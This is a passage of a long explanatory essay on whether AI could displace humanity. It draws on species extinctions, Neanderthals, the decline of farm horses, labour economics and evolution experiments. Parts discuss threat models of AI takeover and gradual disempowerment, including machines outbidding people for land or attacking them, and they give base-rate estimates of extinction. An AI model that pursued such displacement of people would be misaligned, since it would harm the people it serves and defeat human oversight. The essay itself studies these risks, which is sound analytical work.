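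Plants show that competition alone rarely drives a species extinct. In 2008 the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines noted that New Zealand had about 2,000 native plant species and had gained about as many foreign ones that grew wild, roughly doubling the total, yet only three native species had died out. Others may already be headed for extinction, because a plant population can linger for centuries after it stops replacing itself.

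The difference comes partly from refuges, such as the brackish water where the weaker of Hutchinson's two shrimps survives. A predator can follow its prey everywhere it lives. It can also hunt a species to extinction if it has something else to eat. On Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica, a native parakeet lived alongside introduced cats for about 60 years. The parakeet vanished soon after people brought in rabbits, which kept many more cats alive through the winter. Boudry's reassurance that predators rarely wipe out their prey therefore holds best for predators that depend on that prey.

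Freitas-Groff argues that the distinction matters little for AI, because predation, disease and over-hunting are all ways a species expands without regard for its neighbours. This seems right about the motive but not the outcome. Machines that merely outperformed people at most work might leave them a refuge. Machines that took over farmland would destroy that refuge, much as people destroy the refuges of other species when they clear a forest. Machines that deliberately attacked people could pursue them into any refuge that remained.

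### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the closest case to the one at issue, since they were intelligent, used tools and met a rival with very similar needs. They lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. The timing suggests competition, but sharp climate swings and the Neanderthals' consistently small population may also have contributed.

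William Banks and colleagues tested in 2008 whether climate explained the Neanderthals' extinction. They combined dated archaeological sites with climate simulations to work out which parts of Europe suited Neanderthals and modern humans before, during and after a severe cold spell about 40,000 years ago. Much of Europe still suited Neanderthals after the cold spell, but they seemed to be confined to the south while modern humans spread. In Hutchinson's terms, the Neanderthals' realised niche had shrunk even though their fundamental niche was intact. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition had driven the Neanderthals to extinction.

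Their argument depends on the dates. In 2013 Rachel Wood and colleagues re-dated bones from supposedly late Neanderthal sites in southern Spain and found that some were much older than previously thought. If Neanderthals had already disappeared by the end of the cold spell, the southern refuge may never have existed, and climate is harder to rule out as a cause.

In 2016, William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki added culture to the Lotka-Volterra model to study how a small group of newcomers could have displaced a larger resident population. In their version, a more advanced culture lets a population grow larger, and a larger population can sustain a more advanced culture. A small group that arrives with a big enough cultural lead can enter this cycle and push the residents below the size they need to keep up. The newcomers don't have to be more intelligent. Displacement is more likely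 if populations grow faster than cultures change, because the residents then have less time to catch up.

This shows only that competition could have displaced the Neanderthals. Axel Timmermann's 2020 study came closer to testing whether it did, by simulating Neanderthals and modern humans moving across a map as the climate changed, and varying their abilities. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but could not account for the whole extinction. The simulation gave a realistic result only when modern humans were much better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food. That is good evidence for competition if the model includes all the important causes, one of which may be bad luck in small populations.

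In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues investigated whether Neanderthals could have died out without any involvement from modern humans. They simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone was likely to eliminate only the smallest population. They then added the difficulty of finding a mate when people are few, which biologists call an Allee effect. If a quarter or fewer of the women gave birth in a given year, populations of up to 1,000 could die out. When they also added random fluctuations in births, deaths and sex ratios, populations of every size they tried could die out.

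This explanation does not easily account for how long Neanderthals had survived. If small numbers gave them a one in five chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, they would have had only about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting 300,000 years. Something probably changed near the end, and the arrival of modern humans is an obvious candidate. Even without direct conflict, newcomers could have occupied the best valleys and left Neanderthal groups smaller and further apart, which would have worsened inbreeding and made mates harder to find. Vaesen and colleagues themselves allow that modern humans may have contributed in this way.

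Modern humans might not have needed an advantage to replace Neanderthals. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Feldman modelled two equally capable populations, one of which kept receiving migrants from Africa. That population eventually replaced the other by chance alone. Factories could have a similar effect, since they would keep replacing lost machines however well or badly each one competed.

### Extinction and interbreeding

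Neanderthals did not vanish completely. Most people outside Africa get about 1 to 2 percent of their DNA from them, and different people carry different pieces. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared ancient and modern genomes in 2024 and dated the main period of interbreeding to about 50,500 to 43,500 years ago. Such a long period of mixing, some 7,000 years, suggests that modern humans did not simply wipe out the Neanderthals.

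Two other findings from 2024 support the view that Neanderthals were already vulnerable before they went extinct. Joshua Akey's group at Princeton found that modern human DNA had also entered Neanderthals during earlier contacts, which made the Neanderthal population look more genetically varied than it was. Correcting for this lowered the estimated breeding population from about 3,400 to 2,400. Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a late Neanderthal from southern France, nicknamed Thorin, whose lineage had apparently been isolated for about 50,000 years even though other Neanderthals lived nearby.

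If modern humans kept arriving and mating with a population this small, they could have absorbed much of it. In a 2025 model by Andrea Amadei and colleagues, a steady trickle of migrants could replace almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if the migrants had no survival advantage. Neanderthals would then have disappeared as a separate population, though some of their descendants lived on. People can't interbreed with machines, so the nearest equivalent would be the joining Rainey describes, in which something human persists as part of the new population.

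Competition probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals, but the evidence doesn't establish it as the cause. Their small population probably explains why they died out instead of only declining. More than eight billion humans are alive today, so a competitor would have to reduce that number enormously before humans faced the dangers of a small population.

### From cases to a base rate

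Some writers have tried to turn cases like these into a probability. A base rate is how often something happened in similar situations, and forecasters often start from one and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff collected base rates for the arrival of AI more capable than people. The weighted averages for human extinction within 50 years differ by a factor of more than 1,000:

| What AI is compared with | Chance of extinction |
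|---|---|
| A new and much more capable species | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Products that turn out to have a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Other known threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

Small choices within a row matter nearly as much. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species went extinct after humans reached their part of the world. If AI is like humans, that suggests 50 percent. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the others have caused no known extinctions. Dividing by eight gives 6.25 percent, and dividing instead by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11 percent.

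The argument for dividing is that a new intelligent species usually does little harm, but the argument against it is that humans differ from other apes in the respect that matters. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. If danger begins only above some level of ability, and AI exceeds that level, the harmlessness of other apes is very weak evidence about AI.

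Even the megafauna figure covers very different outcomes. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a forum post, notes that Africa lost relatively few large animals, perhaps because they evolved alongside humans, and that dogs did well by partnering with people. A reader replied that humans are the only upright apes left and will probably share the others' fate if they have to compete with AI. But the reply's three examples, *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis*, all disappeared long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Neanderthals may be the only one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo* that modern humans helped to eliminate, which would make the rate about 6 percent. Counting only the human species that *Homo sapiens* met could put the rate at 100 percent, since none of them survives as a separate population.

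*Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes to the other extreme. Humans have never gone extinct, so it argues that any estimate should start from zero. But every species that is still alive has the same perfect record, including those about to disappear. A run without disasters also doesn't make the risk zero. Under the assumptions Freitas-Groff uses for past inventions, if n threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

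0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

Counting seven past inventions gives an estimate of about 6 percent, and counting 81 gives 0.6 percent. The estimate depends on how inventions are counted, for example whether all nuclear weapons count as one or several.

Base rates might also indicate how quickly people would be displaced. *Things usually end slowly* argues that extinctions and the collapse of civilisations have usually taken a very long time, so we should need strong evidence to expect a sudden catastrophe. It also acknowledges that these may be the wrong comparisons. The borophagines' decline took millions of years partly because cats had to evolve and spread. Engineers could redesign machines and build millions of them within a few years.

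The estimates agree more on the kind of displacement than on its probability. Freitas-Groff's overall averages for the probability of human extinction by 2070 range from about 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on the method. His averages for the share of present human resources that AI would control are much higher, about 16 to 26 percent. Species that met a more capable species have lost dominance far more often than they have gone extinct. Humans, for example, now use about half of the world's habitable land, but most other mammal species are still alive.

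Averaging the comparisons doesn't avoid the choice between them, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 50 percent and 0.11 percent is about 25 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds, which Freitas-Groff also uses, gives about 3 percent. A forecaster who uses the megafauna also assumes that AI will affect people as hunters affected mammoths, while one who uses all primates assumes that AI will probably affect people no more than a new species of monkey would.

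## Evidence from economic history: farming, horses and wages

Economic history offers better records of displacement than fossils do. Some people displaced others as farming spread, and engines later displaced working animals. The data from both cases are enough to show who lost what and when.

### How farming spread

Farming yields more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers could live in larger groups and usually won when they competed with foragers for land. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming, which is why Assadi treats farming as a change that nobody chose.

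Farmers were often less healthy than the foragers they displaced. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined the skeletons of 407 adults from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. It found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover. According to the review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, most studies since the 1980s have found that people became shorter when they began to farm, though a few found no change or a small increase. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, ran a greater risk of famine and caught more infections in their permanent villages.

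Ancestry complicates this evidence, because early farmers might have been short even with a good diet. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used more than 500,000 genetic variants to predict the heights of ancient Europeans. Predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived, then rose again, probably because farmers had children with hunter-gatherers, who were genetically tall. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues separated the effects of ancestry from those of diet and health by comparing the heights of 167 ancient skeletons with heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier foragers, the first farmers were still about 3.8 centimetres shorter than predicted. The statistical support was modest, but the result suggests poorer diet or health.

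Less healthy people could still multiply faster because settled women had children closer together, as *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* notes. Suppose foraging women have a child every four years for 20 years, and 40 percent of the children grow up to be parents. Each woman then has two children who become parents, and the population stays level. If farming women have a child every three years over the same period and only 35 percent become parents, each woman has 2.33 who do, and the population grows by a sixth per generation. After ten generations there are more than four and a half times as many farmers, even though each child is less likely to grow up to be a parent. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies while their population grew. The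 paper suggests that their bodies may have put energy into reproduction at the expense of growth.

Ancient DNA indicates that migrants brought farming to much of Europe. *Ancient genomics* describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was genetically closer to today's southern Europeans than to three hunter-gatherers who lived in Sweden around the same time. Farmers and foragers there evidently remained separate populations for a while. The change was more abrupt in Denmark, where farmers replaced the local foragers about 5,900 years ago with very little mixing, according to a 2024 study of 100 ancient genomes by Morten Allentoft and colleagues. Roughly a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the grasslands north of the Black Sea largely replaced those farmers.

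Competition over land favoured farmers because their population grew faster than the foragers', even though farmers were worse off. Machines wouldn't have to live well, or even be conscious, to spread in the same way. But the spread of farming is a poor guide to whether machines would drive humans extinct, because foragers could marry farmers or learn to farm, and many left descendants.

### Machines that needed horses

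Early machines increased the demand for horses. Railways carried far more goods than roads had, but horses still hauled them between the stations and the customers. The historian Ann Norton Greene writes in *Horses*, in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, that horses also pulled the new mechanical reapers on farms and the streetcars in cities. When influenza struck Philadelphia's horses in 1872, the city came to a halt for several days. By 1900 it had nearly 50,000 horses.

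Britain followed the same pattern. The history blog richardjohnbr reports that the number of heavy private carriages rose from 30,000 in 1840 to 120,000 in 1870, as the railways spread. Figures from the LMS Society show that the four big railway companies still owned 18,083 horses in 1923.

Steam engines failed to replace horses in the fields. White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that steam tractors weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and sometimes exploded. Early petrol tractors were good at ploughing, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing maize or cotton without damaging the crop, so farmers kept horses for that. General-purpose tractors, which arrived in the mid-1920s, could do both jobs.

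According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines figures from that paper with figures from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
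| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

The decline began earlier in England, where the number of working horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. These figures come from a well-known passage by the economist Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* from The Geography of Transport Systems.

### Why cheaper horses were not enough

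Clark observes that every horse could always have kept its job at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for its feed. Any worker could find an employer if their wage could fall without limit, but a worker who has to eat needs a wage that covers food, and employers may not be willing to pay that much.

In the United States, the inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep by lowering the price of feed. A farm horse needed the crops from about three acres, and farm horses and mules together consumed the output of about 22 percent of the harvested cropland. As farmers replaced animals, they could use this land to grow food for sale, which lowered crop prices. Olmstead and Rhode argue that these price changes kept horses competitive for a time, and that they explain why farmers used tractors and horses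 side by side for decades.

Falling prices also discouraged breeding. Suppose a horse does work worth $90 a year, costs $60 a year to keep and works for ten years. Ignoring interest, a farmer would pay up to $300 for it, so a breeder who can rear one for $250 makes a profit. If tractors reduce the value of its work by 11 percent, to $80 a year, the horse is worth only $200, and breeding no longer pays. Farmers would still keep the horses they had, because each earned more than its upkeep. They would have a reason to get rid of a working horse only if the value of its work fell by more than a third, to below $60 a year.

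American breeders behaved much like this. Olmstead and Rhode examine the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of rearing one. A lasting 10 percent fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts, relative to all horses, by about 7 to 9 percent. By 1931 breeders were producing about half the colts needed to replace the animals that died. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935.

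Farmers later sent many of the remaining animals to slaughter. Csorba reports that about 49 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

Horses survived, mostly as animals that people kept for enjoyment, and their numbers partly recovered. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million in the United States, almost all kept for recreation. In Britain, the number of thoroughbreds increased slightly between 1924 and 1934 while the total number of horses fell by a third, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935).

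### What comparative advantage protects

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The gains come from differences in how much of one thing each party has to give up to produce another.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or two repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a design. If the person does two of the AI's repairs, the AI saves six minutes, enough time to produce ten more designs. The AI's owner could give the person six of those designs for the hour's work and keep the other four. The person would then have six designs instead of the one they could have produced in that hour.

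In the same example, the owner would never give up more than ten designs for the hour of human work, because the AI could do the repairs itself in the time it takes to make ten designs. If the AI became ten times faster at repairs but no faster at designs, the limit would fall to one design. Comparative advantage means that people can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to live on, just as horses' comparative advantage in some kinds of work didn't guarantee that they would earn their keep.

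In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

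Comparative advantage might seem to reserve some bottleneck work for people. But in Restrepo's model the supply of human labour is fixed, so any bottleneck left entirely to people would eventually hold back the rest of the economy. Computers therefore end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, even if people work alongside them. A person's wage in that work becomes

wage = value of one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the person

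People doing supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate that work, since otherwise employers would automate it. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy. Labour's share of income is at most 50 percent if computers can do as much work as all people together, and at most 1 percent if they can do 99 times as much. This decline can happen without anyone's wage falling.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could leave, produce things for one another in the old way and be better off. Particular workers could still lose badly, because pay in an occupation drops at once when a new method lets computers do the last of its tasks that only people could do.

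### When people and machines need the same land

Workers who left to set up their own economy would need land, energy and materials. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument breaks down if these are scarce, because the workers would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

A small model shows what can go wrong. Suppose an economy has 100 units of land and 100 workers, and

output = √(land × labour)

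Output is then 100. In a competitive market with this formula, half of it goes to labour and half to landowners, so each worker earns 0.5. If a machine can do one worker's job at a running cost of 0.1, firms add machines until another unit of labour produces only 0.1, which happens when people and machines together supply 2,500 units. Output rises fivefold to 500, but each worker's wage falls to 0.1, which is not enough to live on if a person needs 0.2.

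Landowners do very well, because rent has risen from 50 to 250. If the 100 people own equal shares of the land, each receives 2.5 in rent and 0.1 in wages, compared with a total of 1 before the machines came. If a few people own all of it, the rest can't afford to live, even though the economy is five times larger. Restrepo similarly notes that wages and income from land would still rise in total, though a higher total doesn't protect people who own nothing. He also expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

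The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discussed this danger in 2018 and called it Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people close to subsistence. In their version, machines multiply instead of people, and the machines' demand for scarce resources could push human workers below subsistence. They argued that governments could in principle prevent this by taxing the winners and compensating the losers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses Korinek and Stiglitz's distinction between earlier machines, which mostly automated narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, and AI, which might replace people in nearly all mental work.

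Machines that did only part of a job made horses more valuable, and horses declined when an engine could do the whole job. In a graph by Kulveit and colleagues, wages follow a similar course, rising during the early stages of automation and collapsing shortly before it is complete. High wages today are therefore weak evidence about what would follow full automation, as in the Darwinian honeymoon.

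### Whether people are like horses

The comparison has limits. Horses owned no land, so none of the rent from their former pastures went to them. They couldn't vote for a tax on tractors or a ban on slaughter. Farmers bought tractors to serve human customers, whereas people are the customers for most of what the economy produces, with consumer spending making up about 70 percent of US GDP. Parents also don't decide whether to have children by comparing the cost of raising them with the wages the children will earn.

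These differences are large, and the land example shows how much ownership alone could change. If people keep their property and political power, they could live comfortably without working, more like retired people with good pensions than like horses.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections may depend on people being useful. Most people have money to spend because they earn wages, and strikes work because employers need workers. States have needed their citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and fight in wars, which gave rulers reasons to educate them and extend their rights. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies and relied on AI for administration and defence would have less reason to listen to voters. Property is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on a state to enforce it.

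Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money lobbying against limits on replacement, and the resulting laws would increase their profits further. AI could also shape the news and entertainment through which people form their political opinions. All of this could happen without an AI seeking power or deceiving anyone.

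Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but lose their dominance and have little influence over an economy that mostly serves machines. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy stops maintaining the supply chains people depend on, and the human population could shrink or die out.

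Their argument shows how the protections could weaken, but not that they must. Pensioners in rich democracies no longer work, yet they keep their property and often have more political influence than the young. Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has since shared much of the oil wealth. Both examples are limited, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs its citizens' labour. Still, they suggest that a group can keep its rights after its work is no longer needed, and that countries would do better to settle who owns the new wealth before work loses its value.

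The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while some bottleneck still required human work, the people doing that work would keep much of their bargaining power.

### Labour's share of income in 2026

American workers now receive a record low share of what the economy produces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 65 percent just after the Second World War, according to Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026). Wages and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, a separate measure, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that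 this share was about 58 percent in 1970, and that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 with a share below half.

Most of this decline came before AI could have had much effect. *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the Bureau's measure has averaged about 55.6 percent in the 2020s, so AI and all other recent causes can account for at most about 3 points of the 12-point fall since the 1940s. Older causes include weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing abroad. *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* (McGeever, 2026) cites figures showing that productivity rose by more than 90 percent between 1980 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by only 33 percent.

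AI can also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. Suppose workers earn 530 of an economy's 1,000 units of income. If a boom in chips and data centres adds 20 units, all of it profit, labour's share falls from 53 to 52 percent, though no one has lost a job or taken a pay cut. This would reduce workers' relative economic power, but it wouldn't be evidence that machines were doing their work.

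Wages and employment are weak but have not collapsed. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that inflation-adjusted weekly earnings barely changed in the first half of 2026. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in September, when employers added only 29,000 jobs. Analysts at Goldman Sachs project that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs as companies adopt it, but they also expect new jobs to appear. Amazon and other large firms have laid off tens of thousands of people, but McGeever says it is unclear how many of those cuts are due to AI.

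The history of horses suggests that a fall in total employment would be a late sign of displacement. The number of working horses and mules on American farms peaked in 1923, after breeders had cut back sharply. By the mid-1920s, horses accounted for only 15 to 30 percent of new pulling power in most years, but animals still supplied 60 percent of the power in use in 1930. The equivalent early signs for people would be less hiring and training. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon have.

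US employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024. But the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, estimates that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. A smaller supply of workers would also slow job growth while keeping unemployment low, and these national totals can't separate that effect from AI's.

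## Experiments with evolving microbes, programs and language models

Experimenters can repeat a competition many times, change one condition and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do this with a whole economy, for example by rerunning 2025 without AI to see how many jobs employers would have added. Biologists have used such experiments to study evolution for decades, and researchers have recently begun to run them with language models.

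### RNA that only had to copy itself

The virus Qβ infects bacteria and stores its genes in a strand of RNA. Inside a cell, this RNA is used to make the virus's coat and part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA in a test tube that already contained the enzyme and the raw materials. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, then repeated this step 74 times. They gradually shortened the wait to five minutes to favour the RNA that copied fastest.

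After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83 percent of its length. The shortened RNA produced new RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight. Because each molecule was only 17 percent as long as the original, it produced about 15 times as many molecules in the same time (2.6 ÷ 0.17).

The original RNA had gone extinct in the tubes, displaced by its descendants. But the descendants no longer carried the instructions for the enzyme, so they depended on people to supply it. Among real bacteria, they would have died out and the slower original would have survived.

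This is the experiment behind the warning in *Technology will destroy human nature*. The essay gives the final length as 220 units after 74 generations, but the 1967 measurements imply about 500 units after 74 transfers, each of which included several rounds of copying. The experiment shows that a lineage can quickly lose an ability it no longer needs. Whether people would lose friendship or art in the same way depends on whether those things still helped anyone succeed.

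A more recent experiment made the task harder by using RNA that had to encode its own copying enzyme, although the experimenters still supplied the machinery for making the enzyme. According to *RNA World Modeling*, the experiment produced both host and parasitic RNAs, and the dominant kinds kept replacing one another.

### Bacteria that made room for their descendants

In 1998 Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano tested whether new niches produce new kinds of organism. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in vials of broth, starting each population from a single cell. They left some vials still and shook the others.

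The bacteria in the still vials diversified within three days. The ancestral "smooth" type lived in the broth. A mutant called the wrinkly spreader formed a mat at the surface, where it could get both oxygen and food, and a third type, the fuzzy spreader, also became common. In the shaken vials, where conditions were the same throughout, no new types appeared. When Rainey and Travisano shook populations that had already diversified, most of the variety disappeared, but it came back when they stopped.

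They also tested whether a few cells of one type could increase among a large population of another. This happened in five of the six possible combinations, but fuzzy spreaders did not increase among wrinkly ones. Rarity was an advantage partly because a successful mat grew too heavy and sank.

The bacteria had helped to create the niche at the surface, a process called niche construction. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* explains that the first colonists produce the difference in oxygen between the surface and the broth below. The new type that benefited from this didn't eliminate the older, smooth bacteria, because the vial had more than one niche.

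The timing of arrival also mattered. In 2007 Tadashi Fukami and colleagues put a mat-forming strain and the smooth type in the same vials. If they added the mat-forming strain before the smooth type, or within six hours after it, the smooth type produced little variety of its own. Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007), in *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms*, likewise found that newcomers diversified less when residents already filled the niches. But *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* mentions an experiment in which competition between closely related strains increased diversification.

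These experiments lasted days and involved a few niches. They show that an early occupant can have an advantage, but not that it can keep that advantage against a much more capable newcomer.

### The bacteria that learned to use citrate

A much longer experiment shows what can happen when a newcomer gains a large new resource. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of broth containing a little glucose. Every day the experimenters move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it goes through about 6.7 generations. The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't live on when oxygen is present.

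After about 31,000 generations, bacteria that could use citrate appeared in one flask. They used it poorly at first, but by 33,000 generations better citrate users had evolved and the population had grown several-fold. Much of the flask's earlier diversity disappeared, but one lineage that couldn't use citrate survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations, or about four years.

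In *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023) worked out how the older type survived. To take in citrate, a citrate user pumps out another molecule, usually one that other bacteria can eat. The older type evolved to live partly on these by-products. The flask had started with one limiting food, glucose, and now had at least five.

The older type came to depend on the citrate users. As it adapted to the by-products, it became worse at competing for glucose, and it did less well when the citrate users were absent. Its numbers also fell, from about 50 million bacteria per millilitre in a full flask before citrate use evolved to about 4 million beside citrate users in later tests, roughly 8 percent of the earlier number. Citrate users can reach about 200 million per millilitre, so the older type made up roughly 2 percent of the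 total.

Between generations 43,500 and 44,000 the older type went extinct. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) tested the obvious explanation, that the citrate users had finally evolved a way to exclude it. Using samples that had been frozen every 500 generations, they revived bacteria from generation 43,500 and ran 20 copies of the next 500 generations. They did the same from generation 40,000.

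The older type survived in all 40 replays. That alone doesn't rule out competition as a contributing cause of the extinction. If the chance of extinction had been 14 percent in each replay from generation 43,500, the older type would still have survived in all 20 of them about 5 percent of the time. But Turner and colleagues also put the older type back among citrate users from after the extinction. Against single strains, it started from very small numbers and increased about a thousandfold in a week. It could also invade whole populations, even ones from 6,000 generations after it had disappeared.

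Chance loss during a daily transfer does not explain the disappearance of the older bacteria either. The flask held at least ten million of them each day, so a transfer should have carried over about 100,000. The chance that it carried none was less than 1 in 10 to the power of 43,000. Turner and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was a rare accident, such as soap left in a flask. The older type was more vulnerable because of its smaller numbers, and it may also have been more sensitive to the accident.

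So competition made the older type less numerous, and something else probably drove it extinct. This resembles one explanation of the Neanderthals' extinction, although researchers can't rerun that from frozen samples as they can with microbes.

Less of the older type's niche was also available as time passed. Among citrate users from generation 50,000, the older type reached only about a tenth of its usual density, because some of these citrate users had begun to move into its niche. A group that loses its position by accident may therefore be unable to regain it fully.

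This was one unusual event in one flask of twelve, and coexistence can last much longer. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes another of Lenski's populations in which two lineages have lived together for over 40,000 generations. One is better at using glucose and the other at using acetate, a waste product. In both flasks, the older or slower competitor survived because its rival left something it could use. Machines might leave people a similar niche, but the owners of machines, unlike bacteria, can decide to stop producing waste once they find a use for it.

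### Parasites in Tierra

Programs can evolve in a similar way if small changes don't usually break them. Farmer and Belin had identified the fragility of programs as the main obstacle to artificial life, and the biologist Thomas Ray tried to overcome it by designing a simulated computer called Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes its language, which has only 32 instructions and lets programs locate code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses.

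Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. He released it into a memory that could hold 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 such programs. Processor time served as energy, memory as living space, and occasional errors supplied variation. No program could write over another's memory. Ray ran all of this on a simulated computer, partly so that nothing that evolved there could run by itself on a real one.

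Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that it produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs lost almost half of their code, including the part that did the copying, and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. These parasites could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much code to copy (Ray 1996, *parasites*).

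Hosts then evolved immunity to the parasites. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, took over the processor time of parasites that tried to use their code. In populations where nearly all the programs were alike, some evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then exploited the groups. The smallest program to appear had 22 instructions. It reproduced almost six times faster than the original, according to the University of Delaware magazine Messenger.

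Tierra is a small example of an ecosystem scenario, since nobody chose which programs to copy. It is good evidence that each successful type can open a niche for the next, which is one part of the old argument. It is weaker evidence that the next type will replace the last, because a parasite that has lost its copying code needs a host and so can't outlive all its hosts.

Greater capability also did not determine which programs did well. The parasites could do less by themselves than the program Ray wrote, and they did well because they relied on other programs' code to copy themselves. Ray had also made copying the only task in Tierra. A program that could also do arithmetic, for example, would have gained nothing from that skill and taken longer to copy.

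### Cooperation across generations of language models

Language models bring many more abilities to such experiments. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in rounds. In each round, one agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. If an agent with 10 units gives 5 to another with 10, the pair's total rises from 20 to 25, but the giver has only 5 left. An agent gains from giving only if later partners reward it. The agents never met the same partner twice, but the giver could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else.

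After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. Vallinder and Hughes ran the game for ten generations, five times with each of three models current in 2024.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average, GPT-4o agents became less so in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little lasting change. The first generation's generosity may also have mattered. In the three runs where Claude agents succeeded, the first generation had given away 50 to 54 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish one.

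Agents could also pay to punish others, which gave them a way to enforce cooperation. With this option, Claude agents punished in less than 0.1 percent of encounters and grew richer on average, while Gemini agents punished in about 14 percent and became much poorer.

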